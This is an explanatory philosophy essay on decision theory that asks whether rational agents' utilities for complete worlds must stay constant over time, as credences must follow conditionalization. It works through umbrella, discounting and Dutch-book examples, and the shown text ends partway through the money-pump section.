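# Must a Rational Person's Values Stay the Same? Coherence over Time for Utilities and for Credences

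## Beliefs, values and the question of change

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she does not know what her choices will bring about. Decision theorists usually describe such a person with two functions. Her credence function represents how likely she thinks each possibility is, and her utility function represents how much she values it. Both tend to change over a lifetime, as people revise their opinions in light of what they learn and come to care about things that once didn't matter to them.

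A traditional view holds that credences should change with the evidence, but that the utilities a rational person assigns to complete possibilities, with every detail filled in, should never change. One can also accept the rule about credences and reject the rule about utilities, or reject both. The disagreement affects how we judge practical cases such as that of Blandine, whom Pettigrew (2018) describes in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. For years she wanted to play in a band, then she lost the wish entirely and committed herself to particle physics. If she learned nothing that explains the change, was it irrational, or only something that happened to her?

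### Worlds, credences and utilities

Possibilities can be more or less specific. The possibility that it will rain tomorrow is coarse, since rain could come in any number of ways. A *world* is the most specific kind of possibility, a complete way things could be, past and future included, which settles everything the person cares about. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A *utility function* assigns numbers to worlds, with higher numbers for the worlds the person values more. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, sets up decision theory with much the same ingredients. The numbers measure whatever motivates a person, which need not be her own pleasure or welfare. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, mentions a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades, and she has a utility function just as a hedonist does.

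The stock illustration, familiar from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Suppose she cares about the weather, about staying dry and about having her hands free, and about nothing else. Every world then falls under one of four headings, and worlds under the same heading have the same utility for her:

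| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 7 |
| No umbrella | 0 | 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by her credence that it will. When she wakes, her credence in rain is 0.3. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.7, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she should leave it. Over breakfast she hears a forecast of showers, and her credence in rain rises to 0.6. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.4, and leaving it has an expected utility of 4. (The two acts tie at a credence of one third.) She has changed her mind about what to do without any change in the utilities in the table.

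The walker can also regard things other than worlds, such as rain, as good or bad. The *desirability* of such a thing is the average utility of the worlds in which it holds, weighted by how likely she takes each world to be if it holds. Richard Jeffrey proposed this rule in the 1960s, and it makes desirability depend on belief. Suppose she is already out and thinks there is an even chance that she has her umbrella with her. Rain then has a desirability of 3, halfway between 6, the utility of rain with the umbrella, and 0, the utility of rain without it. When she finds the umbrella in her bag, the desirability of rain rises to 6.

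### Three ways for a preference to change

Much apparent fickleness, like the walker's change of mind, comes from news. In one of Schwarz's exercises, a person wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. Her underlying preferences need not have changed. She may all along have preferred a party without Bob, or one with Bob and free beer, to an evening at home, and an evening at home to a party with Bob and no free beer. Each piece of news changed her credences among these possibilities, and so changed how desirable the invitation was to her.

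In such a change, the utilities of worlds stay fixed and the person only learns some fact, so the new desirability of anything equals its old desirability in combination with that fact. Before the walker looked in her bag, rain was worth 3 to her, and rain with the umbrella in her bag was worth 6. Once she has looked and found the umbrella, rain is worth 6 to her.

Tastes also change, often without new information to explain the change. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) presents a principle he calls Desire Reflection as a version of the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. A footnote clarifies how the principle applies to changing tastes. Someone who prefers the taste of bananas today and knows she will prefer the taste of oranges tomorrow complies with it. She violates it if she now prefers to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing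 that tomorrow morning she will prefer to receive an orange for that lunch.

A person's tastes can change without changing her utility function, because a world already includes what she eats each day and how much she enjoys it. Suppose a woman wants her lunches to taste good, and she likes bananas on Monday and oranges on Tuesday. She gives a high number to worlds where she eats a banana on Monday and an orange on Tuesday, and she gives them that same number on both days. The forbidden case involves two worlds that differ only in Tuesday's lunch and its consequences. If she prefers the banana world on Monday and the orange world on Tuesday morning, though she has learned nothing in between, then the value she gives to a complete world has changed.

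Because a world includes its history, assigning utilities to worlds can also account for some behaviour that economists have found puzzling. In Schwarz's example, Emily is indifferent between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one, and then turns down £1 to swap. If she minds parting with what she owns, she can value a world in which she gives up a red mug differently from one in which she never had it, so a single utility function fits both choices.

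The umbrella example can show how a change in the value of worlds affects a decision. Suppose the credence in rain stays at 0.6, but the walker comes to mind getting soaked less, so that the value of the wet walk rises from 0 to 5. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, against 6.4 for taking it. If rain on her neck has merely become less unpleasant, the case is like the fruit example, because a world includes how the rain feels. The umbrella example requires her to value the same wet walk more, with the same discomfort.

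Her ranking of the four headings has not changed, and the wet walk is still at the bottom. But her utilities have changed, because the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. Doubling every number in the table and adding 3 would have left her utilities the same, since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a rescaling never alters which act comes out best. So a person keeps the same utilities if her numbers on two occasions differ at most by such a rescaling.

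The same distinction divides Pettigrew's examples. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, by which age he will probably not enjoy it. If he cares about enjoyment whenever it comes, he can turn the offer down based on his current values. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension payments to charity once he retires, knowing that in retirement he will prefer the money to go to his children. His ranking of two uses of the same money at the same date will reverse, and only this kind of change conflicts with the traditional view.

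It can be hard to tell from someone's behaviour whether her beliefs or her values have changed. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home may have heard a better forecast, or she may have stopped minding the wet. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes could account for changing fashions and even for heroin addiction. On their account, people who have given up the shoulder pads they wore in the 1980s have wanted social distinction all along. An explanation with constant utilities can fit the behaviour without being true, and for Fernando it would be strained, since one would have to credit him with a lifelong wish that favours charity until he retires and his children afterwards. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Richard Bradley holds instead that a change of preference can be a judgement, a matter of making up one's mind, and need not result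 mechanically from fixed intrinsic desires plus information.

In *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman (2017) doubts that people have preferences among complete worlds, since worlds are too large and complex for anyone to think about individually. This seems right as psychology. Schwarz's notes suggest that a person need only rank what he calls her concerns, which are possibilities detailed enough to settle everything she cares about, such as the walker's four. This is only a partial answer, because a change of values can change her concerns. If the walker starts to care whether her umbrella gets in other people's way, "umbrella, dry" no longer has a single value for her, and comparing her old utilities with her new ones requires possibilities detailed enough for both. Complete worlds are an idealization that guarantees enough detail.

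### Requirements at one time and over time

A *synchronic requirement* governs how attitudes held at one time fit together. For instance, the walker's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1, and her choice must fit the credences and utilities she has when she makes it. A *diachronic requirement* governs how attitudes held at different times fit together.

The rule of maximizing expected utility is synchronic, meaning that it applies only to the credences and utilities a person has at a given time. If the walker's credence had jumped from 0.3 to 0.6 without any forecast, her choices before and after the jump would both have satisfied the rule. The same is true of values, as the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) shows. Paul, a philosopher, writes about choices that may change what the chooser values, such as whether to have a child.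 According to the post, her challenges to decision theory are serious but supply no counterexample to the consistency axioms on preferences, which traditional theorists regard as the substance of their theory. Anyone who objects to the unprompted jump in credence, or to the walker's new tolerance of getting wet, therefore needs a further principle.

The usual rule for updating credences is *conditionalization*. When a person learns exactly E, her new credence in any hypothesis H should equal her old credence in H given E. Suppose that on waking the walker had credence 0.4 that the forecast would announce showers, and 0.24 that it would announce them and rain would follow. Her credence in rain given such a forecast was then 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6. If she hears the forecast announce showers and learns nothing else, her new credence in rain should be 0.6.

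The *fixed-utility requirement* is the claim that a rational agent's utilities for complete worlds do not change over time. Lenman quotes a version of it from Brian Hedden's 2015 book *Reasons Without Persons*. Hedden, who rejects the requirement, states it in terms of preferences over maximally specific possibilities. It is stricter than Arntzenius's ban on foreseen reversals because it also rules out unforeseen ones. But it still allows the walker to respond to forecasts and the fruit-eater to lose her taste for bananas.

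Part of the motive for treating beliefs and values differently is the idea, which Schwarz traces to David Hume, that evidence has no bearing on basic desires. On this view, any assignment of utilities to a person's concerns is compatible with any credences. If so, a forecast can give the walker a reason to change her credence in rain but no reason to change how much she values a wet walk, and a change made for no reason looks arbitrary. But if no evidence could count against a person's basic values, none could count in their favour either, and it is not obvious what reason she has to keep them.

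Both principles can be read narrowly or widely, a distinction Hedden draws for diachronic requirements in general in *Time-Slice Rationality*. On the narrow reading, a person who had certain attitudes yesterday ought to have the matching ones today, even if yesterday's were defective. On the wide reading, she ought only to avoid the mismatched combination. If a man used to value cruelty and has stopped, the narrow fixed-utility requirement obliges him to go on valuing it. The wide requirement still faults the combination of his past and present values, but he could have avoided that combination by never valuing cruelty at all.

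### One person at two times

Neither principle applies to just any two sets of attitudes. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.3 on Monday and her neighbour's is 0.6 on Tuesday, nobody has violated either principle. Meacham (2010) points out in *Unravelling the Tangled Web* that a constraint on a subject's beliefs at different times needs some way of picking out the same subject at those times. He calls the relation that does this "epistemic continuity". He is drawn both to identifying it with ordinary personal identity and to explaining it through something like psychological progression, but he commits to neither.

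Values need such a relation as much as beliefs do. A *stage* is a person as she is at one time. Using the term does not commit us to the metaphysical doctrine that people are made of temporal parts, and Hedden disclaims that doctrine for his own term, "time-slice". *Personal continuity* is whatever relation makes an earlier and a later stage count as the same person. It may be the survival of a body or a brain, or a chain of memories, intentions and character traits.

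Continuity might bear on values in one of two ways. Keeping the same values might be part of remaining the same person. In that case nobody could break the fixed-utility requirement, because a stage with new utilities would belong to somebody else, and the man drawing Fernando's pension would not be Fernando. Alternatively, a person might survive the change, and being the same person might make the change irrational. The traditional view makes sense only if people can survive such changes and ought not to undergo them.

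In ordinary talk, at least, people can survive changes in their values. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, observes that people and their systems of values change constantly throughout their lives, so a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept of it at another. He describes this as one person with two concepts of the good, as most people would. This leaves open whether being one person over time requires anything of her utilities or her credences. On the no-constraints view, it requires nothing of either.

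## The two requirements side by side

Conditionalization and the fixed-utility requirement both connect an earlier stage of a person with a later one, and each fits on a line. Let P0 and u0 be the walker's credence and utility functions when she wakes, and P1 and u1 the functions she has after breakfast. If E is the whole of what she learns in between, conditionalization requires that, for every proposition H,

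P1(H) = P0(H given E).

The fixed-utility requirement is that there be two numbers a and b, with a greater than 0, such that, for every world w,

u1(w) = a · u0(w) + b.

The same a and b must apply to every world, so only the zero and the unit of the walker's utility scale can change. The second formula does not contain E, so the requirement on her utilities is the same whatever she hears at breakfast.

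Decision theorists have assumed the second formula more often than they have argued for it. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) write in *Preference Change* that preferences were treated as static for most of decision theory's history. Meacham defines a decision problem by a person's current credences, current utilities and available acts, which allows her utilities to differ from one problem to the next. But in his example of Eve, whom Satan offers one slice of apple after another, he gives her a single set of utilities for the whole sequence. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius mentions that one might think a world must be equally desirable at all times, but he takes no position on this.

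Hedden rejects the requirement because he thinks no rational requirements link different times. Taken literally, the wording Lenman quotes from him is also weaker than the formula, because a ranking of worlds gives their order but not the size of the gaps between them. The walker whose dislike of getting soaked weakened still ranked the worlds in the same order, so she would satisfy Hedden's version and violate the formula. Capturing the gaps also requires her preferences among gambles with worlds as prizes.

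### What each requirement holds fixed

At first sight the two requirements treat the two functions in opposite ways, since credences move and utilities stay put. But conditionalization holds something fixed too. Hedden describes it as an operation on worlds: give credence 0 to every world in which E is false, and scale up the rest until they add up to 1. Here is the operation for the walker, who learns that the forecast announces showers:

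| | Credence on waking | Credence after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Showers announced, rain | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Showers announced, dry | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| No showers announced, rain | 0.06 | 0 |
| No showers announced, dry | 0.54 | 0 |

Among the worlds the forecast doesn't rule out, the odds of rain are 3 to 2 both before and after it. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley splits conditionalization into two conditions: the person becomes certain of E, and her credences given E stay the same. He calls the second condition rigidity.

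The same point holds over a lifetime. If a person always conditionalizes and forgets nothing, her credences at any time are her initial prior conditional on everything she has learned since, and that prior never changes. Hedden's substitute for conditionalization also uses a fixed prior, but it makes no reference to the person's past credences. As Lenman reports it, each stage should have the credences that a uniquely rational prior assigns given that stage's total evidence. Hedden also holds that there is a uniquely rational set of preferences among worlds, and he prefers a version on which it does not vary with the evidence. On that version, any two fully rational stages would have the same preferences among worlds, whether or not they belonged to one person. A person who was always fully rational would therefore keep the same preferences among worlds, even though Hedden denies that she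 has to match her past ones.

The rule for desirability when utilities stay fixed is very like conditionalization. With D0 and D1 for the walker's desirabilities before and after she learns E, it is

D1(X) = D0(X and E).

Now let X be a single world w in which E is true. Since E already holds in w, learning E does not change the desirability of w. It does change the credence in w, from P0(w) to P0(w)/P0(E). Credences must sum to 1, so when E rules out some worlds, the credences in the remaining worlds have to rise. Utilities don't have to sum to a fixed total, so they need no such adjustment.

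A traditional agent has a fixed prior, a fixed utility function, and a growing stock of evidence. The remaining difference between credences and utilities is that there can be reasons to change a credence, such as evidence for or against rain. A complete world leaves nothing open for evidence to settle, and on the traditional view nothing else could change its utility. Formally, swapping one's prior for another on a whim is the same sort of change as swapping one's utilities on a whim. Anyone who thinks only the first is irrational needs some further difference between belief and value to explain why. But the likeness does not show that both are irrational, because one might also doubt that a prior has to stay the same.

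Bradley has doubts of roughly that kind. Someone told him that a magpie with young in the nest may dive-bomb anyone who disturbs it. His credence in an attack, given young in the nest, rose considerably, but he found it hard to name a proposition he had learned that would produce this change by conditionalization. A defender of conditionalization can answer that he at least learned that someone told him this. This answer requires assuming that he already had an opinion about every remark anyone might make, much as Stigler and Becker assumed that people have a constant wish for distinction that explains every change of fashion. The assumption about Bradley may be a good idealization, but like theirs, it is not a finding about actual people.

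When evidence falls short of certainty, Bradley uses a rule from Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the walker half hears the radio, and her credence that it announced showers rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Her credence in rain is 0.6 given such an announcement and 0.1 otherwise. If those two conditional credences stay fixed, her new credence in rain is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Here too, the conditional credences stay rigid while her other credences change with the evidence.

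### Comparing utilities, and telling them from credences

Credences have a natural scale, with 0 for what a person rules out and 1 for what she is sure of, so we can say that her credence in rain is the same today as it was yesterday. Utilities have no such fixed points. Arntzenius points out that if a person's desirabilities at a time merely represent her preferences at that time, there may be no fact about whether something is as desirable to her today as it was yesterday. One could set a common scale by requiring that worlds, at least, stay equally desirable to her over time. But this assumes the fixed-utility requirement, so the equal numbers that result can't be evidence for it.

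The formula with a and b avoids this problem because it depends only on the ratios of gaps between utilities. At first, the walker's utility for having an umbrella in the rain is 6 above the wet walk and 4 below the dry walk without an umbrella, a ratio of 1.5. After the wet walk rises from 0 to 5, the gaps are 1 and 4, a ratio of 0.25. No choice of zero and unit turns one set of numbers into the other, so her utilities have changed.

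This solution cannot register a uniform change in how much she cares. Suppose that everything, good and bad, comes to matter half as much to her. Every gap halves but the ratios stay the same, so by the formula her utilities have not changed. Many people would say that her values had faded. Registering this requires a comparison between how much she cares now and how much she cared then, which her preferences at either time do not contain. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) points out that numbers for length or temperature represent comparisons such as "longer than" and "warmer than", and that someone who takes numerical desirabilities as basic has to explain where they come from. Anyone who claims that a world has strictly the same utility at two times owes a similar explanation.

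A different difficulty is that preferences may not reveal which of the two functions has changed. Suppose the walker's credences in rain and in dry weather are 1/2 and 1/2. Write u for the utility an act leads to if it rains, and v for the utility it leads to if it stays dry. She ranks acts by u/2 + v/2. Now take another woman with credences 3/4 and 1/4, who values everything that happens in the rain at 2u/3 and everything that happens in the dry at 2v. She ranks acts by

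3/4 × 2u/3 + 1/4 × 2v = u/2 + v/2.

With the utilities from the umbrella table, both women get 6.5 for taking the umbrella and 5 for leaving it. They will also agree about every other act whose results depend on the weather, so none of their choices will show that one thinks rain is more likely than the other does.

The same trick works over time. Suppose a forecast raises the walker's credence in rain from 1/2 to 3/4 while her utilities stay fixed. Her new preferences are also those of somebody who ignored the forecast, kept her credence in rain at 1/2, and came to value outcomes in the rain one and a half times as much as before and outcomes in the dry half as much. She satisfies both requirements on the first description and violates both on the second.

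Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, as Strohmaier and Messerli explain, blocks such rival descriptions by requiring the utility of a consequence to be independent of the state in which it occurs. If an extra £10 must be worth the same in the rain as in the dry, at least one of any two such descriptions is ruled out. But Savage's condition can't be applied to worlds, because a world settles the weather and so can't occur both in the rain and in the dry. To apply it, one would need something less than a world, such as the £10, and grounds for thinking that its value to her does not depend on the weather.

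Jeffrey's theory, in which people have preferences among propositions of every kind, faces a similar problem. A theorem of Ethan Bolker's, which Bradley sets out in an appendix, shows that even a complete set of such preferences can fit more than one pair of credence and desirability functions. The numbers above are an example. Suppose the walker gives half her credence to worlds with utility 1 and half to worlds with utility −1. She would rank propositions the same way if she gave the good worlds credence 3/4 and utility 2/3, and the bad worlds credence 1/4 and utility −2. For simplicity, Bradley assumes that her desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, which makes her credence function unique.

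How much this matters depends on what credences and utilities are. If they only summarize preferences, there is often no fact about whether someone has kept the fixed-utility requirement. If they are separate states of mind, other evidence can help answer the question, such as what she heard, what she says she expects and what surprises her. The requirement therefore makes most sense for a realist about both credences and utilities. Realism about preferences is not enough, and Strohmaier and Messerli go no further than that.

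### Discounting the future

Economists have studied one systematic way in which the value of a world can shift with time. Most people would rather have good things sooner, and economists model this by discounting, that is, by giving a later enjoyment less weight. In the standard model, which Callender (2021), in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, traces back to Paul Samuelson, each day's delay multiplies the weight by the same fraction d. This is exponential discounting. Suppose a world gives a person enjoyment worth x0 today, x1 tomorrow, x2 the day after, and so on. Its value to her today is

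V0 = x0 + d·x1 + d²·x2 + …

and its value to her tomorrow is

V1 = x1 + d·x2 + d²·x3 + …

It follows that V0 = x0 + d·V1. Among worlds where today is the same, x0 is constant, so V1 is V0 on a new scale, V1 = a·V0 + b, with a = 1/d and b = −x0/d. An exponential discounter therefore keeps the same utilities, up to a change of scale, for all worlds that share a past.

She does not keep the same preferences between worlds with different pasts, because each sum starts at the present. Let d be 1/2, and suppose one world contains only a feast today, worth 10, and another contains only a snack tomorrow, worth 4. Today she values the feast world at 10 and the snack world at 2. Tomorrow she values them at 0 and 4. By then the comparison cannot affect any choice, since she has either had the feast or missed it, but she has still broken the fixed-utility requirement, which covers all worlds. She could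 comply by also counting past days, with a weight that doubles for each day further back, but it is hard to see a reason to do so.

With hyperbolic discounting, the ranking can reverse even among worlds that share a past. Suppose a person weights anything t weeks away by 1/(1 + t), values money in proportion to its amount, and can have $100 on one date or $110 a week later. When the $100 is twenty weeks away, it is worth 100/21, or about 4.8, and the $110 is worth 110/22, or 5, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the $100 is nine weeks away, both are worth 10. After that she prefers the $100, and on the day itself she values it at 100 and the $110 at 55. Her preference has reversed although she has learned nothing new and both worlds have the same past. An exponential discounter who halves the weight every week prefers the $100 at every distance, always valuing the two sums in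 the ratio 100 to 55.

According to Callender, economists take a theorem that Robert Strotz published in 1955 to show that a plan that was best when a person made it will still be best whenever she reconsiders it if and only if she discounts exponentially. (Not discounting at all counts as exponential, with d equal to 1.) Because of this result, economists came to treat exponential discounting as the rational standard, although Samuelson had called his own assumptions arbitrary. Callender disagrees and argues that other patterns of discounting are often rational.

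*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes clear that the theorem also assumes a person will discount future delays the same way later as she does now. A person who today would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but would wait the extra week if both sums were a year away, holds both preferences at once and has not reversed either. She will reverse only if, in a year's time, she treats the next week as she treats the next week now. If she instead keeps the weights she has attached to calendar dates, she will still be willing to wait when the year is up. The paper cites experiments in which the assumption failed for a substantial number of people.

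So a person can use hyperbolic weights at a single time and still meet the fixed-utility requirement. They violate it when they re-centre the weights on each new present. A taste for variety also shows that utilities can stay constant over time without treating all dates alike. Someone who never wants fish two days running may prefer "fish, vegetables, fish" to "vegetables, fish, vegetables", but have the opposite preference if they eat fish the day before the first meal. A single utility function, held for life, can represent both preferences by assigning values to whole menus.

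### Rules for changing what one values

One could impose requirements other than constancy on utilities. Bradley works out how desirabilities should change in response to beliefs, using rules modelled on those for credences. He measures the desirability of something by its news value, which is how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. What a person already takes for granted is not news, so it is natural to give it the value 0.

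One of Bradley's examples is a lecturer who would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic. Suppose she at first thinks the two equally likely and gives them desirabilities of 5 and −5. A rumour then raises her credence that she will teach decision theory to 0.8. Bradley's rule subtracts the same number k from both desirabilities, where k is the amount by which her prospects have improved. In this case k = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3. The desirability of teaching decision theory falls to 2, because it would now be less of a surprise, and that of teaching logic falls to −8, because it would be a worse blow. The gap is still 10. The desirability of every world also falls by 3, so the change satisfies the fixed-utility formula with a = 1 and b = −3.

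Up to this point the rule is constancy in another guise, and Bradley's paper sets changes of taste aside. But he derives it from a more general rule that can cover them, and Strohmaier and Messerli report that in later work he applies that rule explicitly to changes driven by desire. Divide the possibilities into cells A1, A2 and so on, such as the two courses, and suppose that a change strikes the cells themselves. For each proposition X,

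D1(X) = Σ [D0(X and Ai) + D1(Ai) − D0(Ai)] · P1(Ai given X),

where the sum runs over all the cells. The formula looks forbidding, but for a single world it comes to something simple: the world moves up or down by exactly as much as its cell does. What stays fixed is the person's desires conditional on each cell.

Suppose the lecturer stops dreading logic, though she has learned nothing about it. With the two subjects equally likely, the desirability of decision theory falls from 5 to 2 and that of logic rises from −5 to −2. Logic in the morning was at −4 and logic in the evening at −6, so by the rule they rise to −1 and −3. The gap between morning and evening logic is still 2, but the gap between decision theory and morning logic has shrunk from 9 to 3. No single choice of a and b gives both results, so her change breaks the fixed-utility requirement, even though it is orderly.

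The more finely one divides the cells, the less the rule forbids. If the lecturer also came to prefer teaching in the evening, one could make that change conform by treating morning logic and evening logic as separate cells. With one cell per world, any change conforms. The same is true of Jeffrey's rule for credences. Bradley's rule governs how a change spreads from where it begins, not whether it should have begun. Bradley thinks that rules do not fully settle even how a change spreads, and he borrows Jeffrey's phrase "the art of judgement" for what they leave open.

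Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, whose work Strohmaier and Messerli survey, hold instead that when one preference changes, the person should adjust the others as little as consistency allows. They argue that revising preferences takes effort, that considered preferences are the product of earlier effort, and that plans depend on stable aims. For example, someone who spent months reading two long biographies before ranking them should not discard that ranking without a reason. These are good reasons for a presumption against needless change, but they don't support a ban, because a large enough gain would outweigh them.

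### Evidence about what is good

Both approaches take the first change in a person's values as given. If her desires depended on her beliefs about what is good, evidence about the good could justify such a change. David Lewis argued in 1988 that the simplest form of this dependence is incompatible with Bayesian decision theory. In this form, a rational person desires A exactly as much as she believes that A is good, or D(A) = P(A is good), on a scale from 0 to 1.

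His argument uses a premise called *Invariance*, that learning A does not alter how desirable A is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a version that starts from the thesis that D(A) equals P(A is good). When the person learns A, by Invariance, D(A) stays the same, and the thesis still applies, so D(A) also equals P(A is good, given A). A and "A is good" are therefore independent in her credences. But conditionalization can destroy independence. Suppose the two are independent and she has a credence of 1/2 in each, so that each of the four combinations has 1/4. She then learns that at least one of the two is true, which rules out the combination where both are false. Her credence that A is good rises to 2/3, while her credence that A is good, given A, is still 1/2.

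The paper replies that Lewis's premise, Invariance, is false in the very theory he was using. When the lecturer becomes certain that she will teach decision theory, its desirability falls from 5 to 0, since it is no longer news. What she values has not changed, because the desirabilities of all her worlds have shifted by the same amount, leaving their order and the gaps between them as before. A failure of Invariance in this sense therefore does not violate the fixed-utility requirement.

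Lewis also defended Invariance in a way that matters more for the present question. He thought that if a case is specific enough to settle what is good as well as what happens, one can value it by the hypothesis about goodness built into it and need not consult one's own opinions. His example is a case in which pain is the sole good and everyone is about to suffer it for ever. He valued that case highly but gave it almost no credence. The paper objects that such cases would have to include claims about their own goodness. It prefers a framework by Bradley and Christian List in which each basic possibility is a pair, with one member settling the facts and the other settling how good they are.

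Even without Invariance, the simple thesis fails. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. One may be nearly certain that it would be good to save Ann, and also find it about twice as desirable to save both as to save her alone. No credence can be twice a number close to 1. Goodness has to come in degrees, as it does in a proposal by John Broome. On his account, the desirability of A is the expected goodness of the world if A is true:

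D(A) = Σ i · P(the world is good to degree i, given A).

This follows from Jeffrey's definition of desirability once we sort worlds by how good they are, and Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents can accept it.

Learning A does not alter any credence conditional on A, so the right-hand side should stay the same, but on the news-value scale the left-hand side goes to 0. The paper resolves this mismatch by letting the worlds that count as "good to degree i" change as the scale shifts. It takes this result to support a suggestion in Hájek and Pettit's *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that "good" is indexical, like "here", so what it picks out depends partly on the speaker's attitudes. This reading also blocks Lewis's argument. But if "good" shifts with a person's desires, it is less clear that evidence about the good is evidence about anything independent of those desires. The mismatch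 is only a matter of scale, and it disappears if one stops resetting the value of certainties to 0.

Under Broome's formula, desires can change with evidence while utilities stay fixed. Suppose Blandine, who gave up the band for particle physics, is unsure whether understanding nature or performing music is more worthwhile. A life in physics has a utility of 10 for her if understanding is more worthwhile and 2 if performing is, and the reverse holds for a life in the band. At eighteen she has a credence of 0.2 in understanding, so physics has a desirability of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, and the band has 8.4. Ten years of experience and argument raise that credence to 0.8, so physics now has a desirability of 8.4 and the band 3.6.

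Whether her utilities for worlds have changed depends on what a world includes. If worlds settle only the facts of her career, her utilities have changed, and the fixed-utility requirement would forbid her to learn anything about what is worthwhile. If worlds also settle which life is better, her utilities are constant and conditionalization accounts for the whole change. The second reading fits the definition of a world as settling everything she cares about, provided that she cares about living a worthwhile life and not just about music. But Pettigrew's Blandine learned nothing that explains her change. One can still describe the change as a rise in her credence that understanding matters more, but then it violates conditionalization instead of the fixed-utility requirement.

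## Arguments from exploitation

A critic who calls Blandine's change irrational could argue that changes like hers can cost money. A person who makes them may accept a series of trades that each look good to her at the time, and end up worse off than if she had refused them all. This argument is best known as applied to credences, but it has a counterpart for utilities.

### A sure loss for the walker

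A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to a person, that together guarantee her a loss. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that credences must obey the laws of probability, and David Lewis extended the method to changes of credence. Because the bets in this extension come at different times, philosophers often call them a Dutch strategy. Lewis explains in *Why conditionalize?* (1999) that he wrote his argument as a course handout in 1972, thinking it was already well known, and that Paul Teller published it with his permission.

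We can reuse the walker example with slightly different numbers. Let E be the proposition that showers are forecast and H the proposition that it rains. Her credence in E is 0.5, and her credence in H given E is 0.6. Conditionalization requires her to have credence 0.6 in H if she learns E, but she plans to adopt 0.4 instead. A bookmaker who knows all this makes her three offers.

Before the forecast, he sells her a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if it rains, and promises a refund if the forecast does not announce showers. He also sells her a side bet for 10p that returns 20p if the forecast does announce showers. By her credences, both prices are fair. If the forecast then announces showers, he offers to buy the ticket back for 40p, which is what she now thinks it is worth. Here are her gains and losses in pence:

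| | Showers announced, rain | Showers announced, dry | No showers announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought at 60p | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Ticket sold back at 40p | −60 | +40 | 0 |
| Side bet | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

Buying at 60p and selling at 40p costs her 20p if the forecast is for showers and nothing otherwise. The side bet spreads this loss so that she loses 10p in every case. In general, if she values the ticket at x before the forecast and plans to value it at y afterwards, she loses P0(E) times the difference between x and y. If y is larger, the bookmaker buys first and sells later. She considers the bets merely fair, so she could turn them down without making a mistake, but in a similar example Hedden has the bookmaker add a cent to each deal, which gives her a positive reason to accept.

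The argument also needs the converse result, that people who conditionalize don't face sure losses. If they did, the walker's loss would be no reason to prefer conditionalization. Suppose the walker will conditionalize. Any bet she accepts after the forecast will then have an expected value of at least zero by her credences at that time, which are her present credences given what she will have learned. So the bet also has an expected value of at least zero by her present credences. So does every bet she accepts today, and therefore any finite series of these bets taken together. A series that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so she will never accept one.

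Skyrms, in *Coherence*, reports a more general converse for Jeffrey's rule, which covers uncertain evidence. In his example, a person posts odds on the colour and flavour of a jellybean before seeing it, after a glimpse in dim light, and again on learning its true colour. If her credences about flavour given each colour stay fixed, and the glimpse could leave her with any non-zero credences in the colours, nobody can construct a Dutch strategy against her.

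Few people meet a bookmaker who knows how they plan to change their minds. Skyrms replies that the bookmaker is a dramatic device and that the loss is a symptom of an inconsistency. Someone can make the same bet on rain with the walker in two ways, either by making the conditional bet now, at 60p, or by setting the money aside and betting after the forecast, at 40p. Her plan therefore commits her to two prices for the same bet. Skyrms finds this reading in Ramsey, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that Ramsey mentioned the cunning bettor only in passing.

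### Coffee on Monday, juice on Tuesday

Arntzenius describes a similar trap for desires in *No Regrets*. A woman gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside her door unless she changes her order. On Monday she would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead on Wednesday, but she knows that on Tuesday she will be willing to pay 10 cents to have juice that day instead. So the merchant can charge her 10 cents on Monday to switch her order and 10 cents on Tuesday to switch it back, which leaves her with the juice she would have had anyway and 20 cents poorer. As with the bananas and oranges, her change of mind is a change of utilities only if she already knows on Monday how much she will enjoy each drink on Wednesday.

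The woman's change is certain in this example, while the walker's depended on the forecast, but the merchant can exploit an uncertain change too, with a strategy just like the bookmaker's. Suppose the woman has a credence of 1/2 that she will wake up on Tuesday wanting juice, and on Monday she wants to have coffee on Wednesday even if that happens. The merchant sells her a switch to coffee for 10 cents, which takes effect only if she wakes up wanting juice and is refunded otherwise. He also sells her a 10-cent side bet that returns 20 cents if she wakes up wanting juice. If she does, she pays another 10 cents to undo the switch, so the two switches cost her 20 cents and the bet wins her 10, for a total loss of 10 cents. If she doesn't, the switch is refunded and she loses the same amount on the bet.

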